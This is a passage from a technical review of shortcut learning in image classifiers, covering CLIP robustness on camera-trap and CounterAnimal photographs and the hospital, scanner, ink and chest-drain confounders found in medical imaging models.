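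The largest drop occurred between continents. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report that a CLIP model with a small trainable addition was 84.77% accurate on camera-trap images from Africa, where its training images came from, but only 16.17% accurate on American images. They attribute the drop partly to background, lighting and other environmental conditions. But the animals also differ, and the American images may include species that were absent from training, so the 69-point drop is not comparable with the 22-point drop in Beery and colleagues' study, where the classes of animal stayed the same.

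WildIng, the system that Santamaria and colleagues propose, adds written descriptions. A language model describes the appearance of each species, and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) describes the animal in the photograph. For each species, the final score is

αW + (1 − α)Q

W is the similarity between the photograph's embedding and the species description, Q is the similarity between the two descriptions, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The descriptions are meant to help because a phrase such as "spotted coat and short tail" applies in any landscape. Santamaria and colleagues report that this method improves the accuracy of BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, by 30% when the region changes. WildIng crops the photographs first, which removes most of the scenery, so the descriptions may help mainly by adding information about species that the training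 images lacked.

### CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal tests CLIP models on photographs of the same kind of animal in different surroundings. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand as, for example, "snow", "grass" or "sky". They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background where accuracy was highest became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was lowest became the "hard" group. The dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

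These are some of the zero-shot accuracies of the model that chose the groups:

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Human hand | 17.02% |

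Unlike the pasted pictures in the earlier experiments, these are real scenes without editing faults. But the animal's posture often changes with the background. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, and a vulture in a tree is usually perched. The model may recognise a wading flamingo more easily than a flying one even if it doesn't use the water as a cue.

Wang and colleagues sorted the groups by the model's accuracy, so the names "easy" and "hard" fit. Later papers often describe them as common and uncommon backgrounds, which is a further claim. To test whether the easy backgrounds are more common, Wang and colleagues searched LAION5B, a very large collection of web images of the kind used to train CLIP models, and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each animal's name. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table and less common for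 seven, including the arctic fox and the beaver, but some of the counts are very small. The search may also favour typical scenes, since it returns the images that best match the name.

#### The effect of choosing groups with one model

The model used to choose the groups was 30.2 percentage points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. Selection inflates this figure, because a background also counts as hard if the model did badly on it by chance. The gap also depends on wording, and it fell to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 phrasings instead of using only "A photo of" and the animal's name.

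Other CLIP models lost between about 7 and 24 points, so the difference between the groups isn't peculiar to the model that chose them. Models trained only on ImageNet lost between about 8 and 20. Comparing models of similar design, Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. They then repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model. The table compares the drops in percentage points on the two versions. (ViT and ConvNext are newer network designs than ResNet.)

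| Model | Groups chosen by CLIP ViT-B/32 | Groups chosen by ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, which chose the first groups | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, same training data | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's training data | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, which chose the second groups | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNext-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

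Each of the two models that chose the groups lost 10 to 12 points more on its own version than on the other. All the ImageNet models did worse when an ImageNet model chose the groups, while most CLIP models changed little. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of training data contain different spurious correlations, which is plausible. The results also mean that neither version can be used to determine which kind of model relies less on backgrounds in general.

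#### Larger models and models that chat

Larger CLIP models lost fewer points. Among those trained on the LAION2B dataset, the drop fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. Carefully filtered training data also helped, but more data alone did not. As with the networks tested on ImageNet-9, the more accurate models did not have a lower ratio of errors on hard photographs to errors on easy ones. The error rate on hard photographs was 1.7 times the rate on easy ones for ViT-B/16 and 1.9 times for the largest model.

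Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two early vision-language models that can converse about a picture. With 20 possible answers per photograph, their accuracy fell by 8.3 and 10.0 points from familiar to unfamiliar surroundings, compared with 14.3 for the ViT-L/14 version of OpenAI's CLIP. But they were right on 48% and 40% of the easy photographs, while CLIP was right on 86%. A model that often fails in familiar surroundings has less accuracy to lose in unfamiliar ones, so the smaller drops are weak evidence of robustness.

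### How much of the drop comes from the background

If the background causes the drop, removing it should make the two groups about equally difficult. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They used a separate network to outline the objects in each photograph, replaced everything outside the chosen outline with grey, and enlarged what was left. The gap for a CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They conclude that backgrounds are a factor but perhaps not the main reason the hard photographs are hard.

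In that test, they used the correct label, which no real user would have, to help choose among the possible outlines. This seems to matter little for the gap, because it was 8.8 points when they chose without the label. They also report that the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points for AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline as an extra input. But AlphaCLIP still receives the background, so this smaller change is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

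The grey-background test suggests that the background explains somewhat less than half of that model's gap. This estimate is approximate because enlarging the animals also removes differences in their size, and imperfect outlines may leave some of the background in the image. The remaining 8.5 points could come from differences in pose, light or visibility between the two groups.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, give the background a much smaller role. Their method divides an image into regions of similar content, hides each region from CLIP, and measures how much the similarity between the image and the predicted label falls. They count an error as background-driven if the most important regions lie mostly outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, and the background-driven proportions were 6.23%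 and 7.26%. If these are shares of the errors, as the rest of their breakdown implies, background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. That difference would account for only about a tenth of the gap in error rates between easy and hard photographs.

Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah". Agarwal and colleagues count these as separate from reliance on the background, but the grass behind a jaguar could still lead the classifier to choose "cheetah". The method would find that the animal matters most, because nearly everything that makes a jaguar resemble a cheetah is in the animal itself. The 6% to 7% is therefore better read as the share of errors in which the background dominates than as the share that a different background would have prevented.

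Another experiment in the same paper points to a larger effect. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Faults in the editing may explain part of the drop, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that backgrounds rarely affect classification.

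Large differences between classes also appear in unedited photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the images in each class by the strength of a spurious cue and compared the accuracy of 89 models on the two ends of the ranking. The same classes tended to have large gaps from one model to another, with an average correlation of 0.69. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the photographs the models have in common. As with CounterAnimal, though, the images without the cue might also be harder for other reasons.

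*From What to How* (2025), a newer comparison, is more favourable to CLIP. It tested how well models separate real images of a class from distractors that share a spurious cue with it. CLIP models were more robust than linear classifiers on this test, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP models did much worse when a label was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when an image contained misleading text. Earlier research had identified 50 of the distractors, so the comparison may depend on where the test cases came from, as it does with the two versions of CounterAnimal.

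CounterAnimal is still used despite the dispute. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, uses the easy photographs for training and the hard ones for testing. It describes the two sets as animals in typical and untypical habitats. But a method that helped a model recognise flying flamingos would improve its accuracy on the hard photographs, even if the model still relied on the water just as much.

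## Medical images: hospital, scanner and markings as confounders

A hospital can be a confounder, like the location of a camera trap. Its X-rays contain traces of where they were taken, and a model that recognises these traces can use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease if its rate differs between the hospitals in the training data.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia:

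| | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labels also differ. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images from their written reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so the 34.2% partly reflects a looser definition.

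Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right on 99.98% of the Mount Sinai test images, 99.95% of the NIH images and 95.59% of the Indiana images. One clue was the laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place in the picture to show left or right, which looks different at different sites. But the network could identify the hospital system without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images leave traces in nearly every part of the image.

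They then trained networks to detect pneumonia using data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on other patients. The table gives the AUCs. Its last row is for a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. This rule can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, so its AUC within one hospital is 0.5.

| Training data | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Both test sets pooled | Tested in Indiana |
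|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital's rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 in the internal test and 0.815 in the external test in Indiana. When tested separately at the two hospitals that supplied its training data, it reached only 0.805 and 0.733. It therefore performed no worse in Indiana than at either of them, and the high internal AUC needs explaining rather than the drop.

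### How a pooled AUC can exceed both of its parts

The AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative case, and in the pooled test set the two patients in a pair often come from different hospitals. The shares in this table follow from the number of pneumonia cases at each hospital in the full dataset:

| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Share of pairs | Right when ranked by hospital | Right for the pooled model |
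|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | 100% | at least 98% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | 0% | not known |

Ranking by hospital gets about 86% of all pairs right, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured, because in nearly three quarters of the pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. The 98% is not in their paper but follows from the other figures. To reach 0.931, the pooled model must have ranked at least about 98% of the pairs in the top row correctly, even if it ranked every pair in the bottom row correctly.

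There could be a medical reason for some of this. A very ill inpatient with pneumonia may look more different from an NIH patient than from another inpatient at Mount Sinai. The model trained only at Mount Sinai had no NIH images to learn from, yet the same calculation shows that it ranked about 90% of the pairs in the top row correctly. But adding NIH data to the training set raised this to at least 98%. Meanwhile, the AUC at Mount Sinai only went from 0.802 to 0.805, and the AUC at NIH stayed below the 0.750 of the NIH-trained model. The model became much better at separating patients of different hospitals, but hardly better at detecting pneumonia within either one.

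If the model's threshold were set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in the pooled test set, the model would raise a false alarm for 29% of the patients without pneumonia. With the same 95% target, the figure would be 55% for Mount Sinai patients alone and 77% for either NIH or Indiana patients alone.

Training on data from both hospitals may still have helped, since the pooled model had a higher AUC in Indiana than either model trained at a single hospital. However, the Indiana data contain only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the pooled model's AUC is 0.745 to 0.885, so the ranking of the three models there is uncertain.

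### Changing only the disease rate

Hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so comparing internal and external tests can't show that the difference in rates caused the high internal AUC. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every cohort and the same for men and women. Only the rate at each hospital varied. The table's second column, which is not from their paper, gives the AUC that a rule based on the hospital alone would reach at these rates.

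| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external AUCs were almost the same. The internal AUC rose as the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, whichever hospital had the higher rate, so the pattern can't be due to one hospital having more obvious cases. The researchers set the rates themselves, so this is an experiment on the training data, like Hermann and colleagues' work with backgrounds of different predictivity. The result supports the conclusion that a difference in disease rates makes a network use the hospital as a cue.

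The evidence that this also harms the model elsewhere is weaker. The AUC in Indiana was lower for all four unequal cohorts than for the balanced one, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest-scoring cohort and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one). The pneumonia cases in the unequal cohorts were also less varied. When the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were 9.9% and 0.1%, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients came from the same hospital, which could make a model worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana even if it never used the hospital as a cue.

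### Scanners within one hospital

The problem remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could classify portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

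In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much such differences can contribute to a model's performance. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. A network detected fractures from the images with an AUC of 0.78. But a model given no images, only information such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, had an AUC of 0.89. A network could also identify the scanner perfectly from the image.

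Badgeley and colleagues then tested the fracture network on selected patients. For the patients with fractures, they chose a comparison group without fractures that resembled them in more and more respects:

| Comparison group | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Same age and gender | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

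The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have been no better than chance once these variables no longer predicted fractures. The network reduced each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have made thin fracture lines too unclear to be useful.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's hip fracture model, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison groups. They had fewer variables to match on, so the model may still have relied on a shortcut. But the result suggests that networks can detect hip fractures from the bone itself.

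A model that relies on patient and hospital variables can also mislead a doctor who already knows them. If the patient is old and has recently fallen, the doctor will suspect a fracture, and a model that has picked up the same facts from the image will seem to confirm the suspicion independently. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the network's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent evidence. The combined prediction had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together. This small loss shows that the doctor would be counting some of the evidence twice.

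### COVID-19 data from separate sources

Researchers needed X-rays quickly, so for many early COVID-19 detectors they collected positive images from one source and negative images from another. Every systematic difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. This is the extreme case of confounding, in which the minority groups (here, negative images from the first source and positive images from the second) are empty.

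DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with the 112,120 NIH images, all negative. Their second, intended as an improvement, combined 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, taken from two collections published by the same research team. But the negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positive ones came from several hospitals.

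The model trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on the second dataset. A model trained on the second dataset also did well on its own data and badly on the first, so collecting images within one region did not solve the problem.

#### Other explanations for the drop

Very large networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues also tried a simpler network and a logistic regression on fixed image features. Neither reduced the gap between the internal and external results. Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, found that smaller models did better on the worst group, but DeGrave's team points out that those models were trained with upweighting. This dataset also has no minority examples that a small model would have difficulty fitting, so limiting the model's capacity should not reduce its reliance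 on the shortcut.

Another possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Journals tend to print X-rays in which the disease is visible, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. A model might have learned real signs of COVID-19 and failed on patients who showed none. To test this, the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

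Shortcuts are therefore the best explanation, though the datasets might still have differed in disease severity or patient mix.

#### Swapping the markers

DeGrave and colleagues got more direct evidence by swapping the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (13.85 in log-odds) and fell about 280-fold for the positive one (5.63 in log-odds). They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much.

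The patients' shoulders also tended to appear higher in the positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. Again, about four in 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

These numbers come from individual images, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis. But the random patches make it unlikely that the editing caused the shifts. A marker has no medical connection with COVID-19, so any large response to it is a fault in the model.

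### What an external test can miss

An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, and DeGrave and colleagues found several cues that might work at both the old and new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays entered the body from the front or the back about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. The difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images also appeared in both of their datasets.

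One study concludes that only a minority of its models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that shortcuts were available in the external data. It doesn't measure how much of the remaining performance depended on them.

Zech and colleagues give the example of portable X-ray machines. Staff use them for patients who are too ill to move, so their images may show pneumonia more often at nearly every hospital. A model that responds to the type of machine might pass external tests in many countries and still be of little use to a doctor, who already knows which machine took the image. Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs pose the same problem.

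Other differences between datasets can raise or lower a model's score on external data. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on carelessly labelled images of all kinds could do better on an external test than an internal one if a doctor had selected only clear examples for the external test.

### What a saliency map can miss

Researchers often look for shortcuts with a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs by gradually changing reference images into the image under study and adding up how strongly the output responded to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use those other areas to look for COVID-19.

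The maps were useful here because a marker occupies a small, recognisable place outside the lungs. They are less informative when the confounding signal covers the whole image. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, most individual regions of an NIH X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. A map that highlighted the lungs in such an image could mean that the model had detected pneumonia there or identified the scanner from the texture of the same pixels.

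The maps may also not describe the model at all. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, cite research in which some maps stayed almost the same after the model's weights were replaced with random numbers. Such a map may mostly trace the edges in the image. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of shortcut learning, warn that popular explanation methods often fail to reveal reliance on spurious features. A highlighted marker is therefore a good reason to edit the marker and measure the model's response, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but a map that highlights nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is sound.

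DeGrave's team also used a method that can do more than highlight places in an image. They trained a *generative adversarial network* to turn negative X-rays into images resembling positive ones, and the reverse. In this kind of system, one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The system changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. When it turned a negative image into a positive one, it also made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease. The datasets therefore contained both spurious cues and real signs of disease. The classifiers usually changed their answer when given the transformed images, but because all these features changed at once, this doesn't show how much the lungs contributed.

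### Contrast and sharpness

Even with the markers removed, an image's overall appearance may still indicate which hospital or scanner it came from. X-ray machines and their image-processing software produce images that differ in contrast and sharpness, and cropping can hardly remove these differences. They are also hard to study because disease changes the contrast of the lungs too.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to separate shortcuts from signs of disease. They randomly divided 46,894 X-rays without abnormal findings into two halves, changed the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, the network could only learn about contrast. They trained another network on sharpness in the same way and called both "shortcut detectives".

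Before using the detectives, the researchers tested them on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months. As expected, the detectives could barely distinguish positive from negative patients, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of only one class, the relevant detective separated the classes perfectly. The near-chance AUCs on the unaltered images matter most, because they show that the detectives don't simply respond to COVID-19.

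They then applied the detectives to other COVID-19 collections and compared a diagnostic model trained on COVIDx, a public dataset, with one trained on the Henry Ford data.

| Collection | AUC of sharpness detective | AUC of contrast detective | Diagnosis, trained on COVIDx | Diagnosis, trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
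| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

In COVIDx, a network trained without COVID-19 labels could separate positive from negative patients well by image sharpness alone. The diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had a perfect AUC on its own test set but was little better than chance on the others. The Henry Ford model had an AUC of only 0.78 on its own test set but scored between 0.75 and 0.79 on the others, so comparing the two models by internal AUC would have favored the one that generalized worse.

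The comparison doesn't prove that contrast and sharpness caused the COVIDx model to fail, because that dataset may also contain markers and other traces. Retraining the model after equalising contrast and sharpness would be a better test, but Zhang and colleagues leave such corrections to future work. The detectives also detect only the shortcut they were built for, so an AUC near 0.5 doesn't mean a collection has no other shortcuts.

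### Ink around a mole

Dermatologists often mark the skin with a violet surgical marker before removing a suspicious mole. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes how these markings affected a melanoma classifier that European regulators had already approved as a medical device. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 images.

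The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin beside them. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The mole counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Images | AUC | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 0.969 | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 0.922 | 23 | 58 |
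| Ink cropped out | 0.993 | 23 | 3 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The ink was real and both photographs showed the same mole, so this design avoids the main weakness of pasted backgrounds. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, which would make it a spurious feature that depends on a doctor's earlier suspicion.

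The AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though the classifier became much less useful. The ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, so the melanomas still usually ranked higher, but the classifier's fixed threshold no longer suited the new scores. The scores would be even less useful if a user marked only some moles, because the differences between them would partly reflect the ink.

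Cropping led to fewer false alarms than leaving the skin unmarked, 3 instead of 17. The unmarked pictures had no ink either, so cropping must have helped by doing more than removing ink. As with the camera traps, it also makes the object larger and removes other surroundings, and either change could explain the improvement.

### Editing the disease instead of the marker

Cooke and colleagues add a disease to a healthy person's X-ray and check whether a model also reports diseases they did not add, whereas the earlier experiments changed something irrelevant to the diagnosis. Their editor, RoentMod, changes an X-ray according to a short written instruction, such as one for a mass in the right lung. It uses RoentGen, an image generator trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital.

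Two radiologists judged 800 edited images and found 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the image editor added them less reliably.

They then tested four existing models that each detect several diseases. In all four, adding one disease raised the predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised every prediction of one model, Ark+, by 20 to 58 percentile points, although the researchers considered Ark+ the least affected of the four. They conclude that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. This could lower the average error in ordinary data, where sick patients often have several findings, but it makes each prediction less specific.

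Some of the effect comes from the image editor. When the researchers asked it for other diseases, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most diseases, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. A model that reported an enlarged heart in such an image was therefore often right. This is less likely to explain why adding fluid changed the prediction for a hernia.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their detectives to healthy X-rays generated by RoentGen, and the contrast detective separated these from real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.05. (An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the order reversed.) RoentMod's images could also differ from real ones, though perhaps by less, because it starts from a real X-ray. Cooke and colleagues found no major change in overall pixel brightness, but they acknowledge that the edited images may contain changes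 that people can't see. Running a healthy X-ray through the editor without adding a disease would be a useful control, since any change in the predictions would then come from the editing.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on NIH X-rays and edited copies of them. When they added a single disease to an X-ray, the model's predictions for other diseases changed much less, though it now tended to underestimate them, probably because the researchers had requested only one finding in each edited copy. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, its AUC for five of the six diseases was 1 to 11 points higher than that of a model trained only on the real NIH images, but its AUC for lung masses was slightly lower. The largest gain was for hernias, from 0.784 to 0.898. Only 227 of the 112,120 NIH images are labeled with a hernia, so the edited copies may have helped mainly by supplying more examples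 of a rare disease.

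## Audits of subgroups within a diagnosis

A chest drain in an X-ray, much like ink beside a mole, is there because a doctor has already acted on a suspicion. A classifier that relies on drains will therefore do worst on patients who still need treatment.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding subclasses like this one: labelling them in advance, reviewing the model's errors, and clustering its internal features. All three need only the test data, so nobody has to relabel a large training set. The team published a fuller version of the study in 2020.

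### Labelling the subclasses in advance

In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subclasses that might matter and labels every test case by subclass. The researchers applied this method to a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. The table gives the network's sensitivity, the share of fractures it detected.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
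|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Subtrochanteric (further down the bone) | 29 | 0.957 |
| Pertrochanteric (between the two) | 319 | 0.997 |

Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, by these figures, more than half of the dozen or so that the network missed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the two low sensitivities to rarity and subtle signs. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because subtrochanteric fractures were rarer still and the network missed only about one of them. Low sensitivity for subtle fractures is expected almost by definition, since radiologists call a fracture subtle when it is hard to see. The 0.900 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and it would be more informative alongside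 radiologists' sensitivity on the same 38 fractures.

A network trained on MURA, a public collection of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", did better on the rarest of three abnormal subclasses labelled by a radiologist than on the most common. Its overall AUC was 0.91. The rarest subclass was X-rays showing hardware, such as metal implants, where the AUC was 0.98. The most common was degenerative joint disease, where it was 0.76. The signs of joint disease are subtle, but the labels were also poor. Only 60% of the images in which the radiologist saw degenerative disease had originally been labelled "abnormal".

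Schema completion can't reveal a subclass that is missing from the expert's list. New treatments and newly discovered diseases can also make the list outdated.

### Reviewing the errors

*Error auditing* starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the false positives and false negatives of a public copy of the CheXNet model, trained on the NIH X-rays. He noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled which test images showed drains.

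The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Of the test cases with a pneumothorax, 80% had a drain. When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there wasn't.

The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If the model ranked both kinds of pneumothorax against the same negative images, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, but it is 0.87. The 2019 paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the negative images differed between the subclasses, in which case part of the 17-point gap may come from those images.

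Error auditing doesn't require a list of subclasses, but it does require someone to notice a pattern in the errors. A radiologist can easily spot a drain, but a dangerous condition that occurs only twice in the test set might not stand out, even if the model missed it both times.

### Clustering the model's features

The third approach automates part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took all the test images with one label and extracted the network's internal features for each, just before the final output. They grouped the images with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to its cluster's centre. They tried two to five clusters. For each number, they considered only clusters with more than 100 images and picked the two with the largest difference in error rate. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

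For pneumothorax, 17% of images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that anyone looking through the two clusters would probably have noticed. Clustering failed on bone X-rays, where the high-error and low-error clusters contained similar proportions of hardware (29% and 26%) and degenerative disease (12% and 8%).

This difference makes sense if the network relies on drains, because its features must then represent them clearly. A network that hardly distinguishes worn joints from healthy ones may have no feature that would group the worn joints together. This kind of clustering should therefore be better at finding subclasses created by a shortcut than subclasses whose signs the network has not learned.

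### Whether the untreated cases are just smaller

The drain may not explain the 17-point gap. Doctors may drain large collapses and only monitor small ones, which are harder to see. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* cites evidence that conservative management is possible when the distance between lung and chest wall is at most 35 mm on a CT scan. Drainage could also have the opposite effect, because a successful drain lets the lung expand again and leaves a smaller pneumothorax on the next X-ray.

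In the 2020 paper *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tested CheXNet and another network on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Radiologists had recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether drains were present. CheXNet detected large pneumothoraces better than small ones, with an AUC of 0.818 for those over 2 cm and 0.722 for those under 1 cm.

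But the choice of controls mattered too. Neither network could distinguish untreated cases from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. CheXNet's AUC reached 0.875 for large, drained collapses compared with controls without drains. The size of a collapse can't explain the effect of changing the controls, because the controls have no collapse. As in the bird example, the two minority groups are the ones that break the usual pairing, here the untreated cases and the controls with drains.

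A second study by some of the same researchers allows a direct check on size. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, counted these cases among the patients with a collapse on one side:

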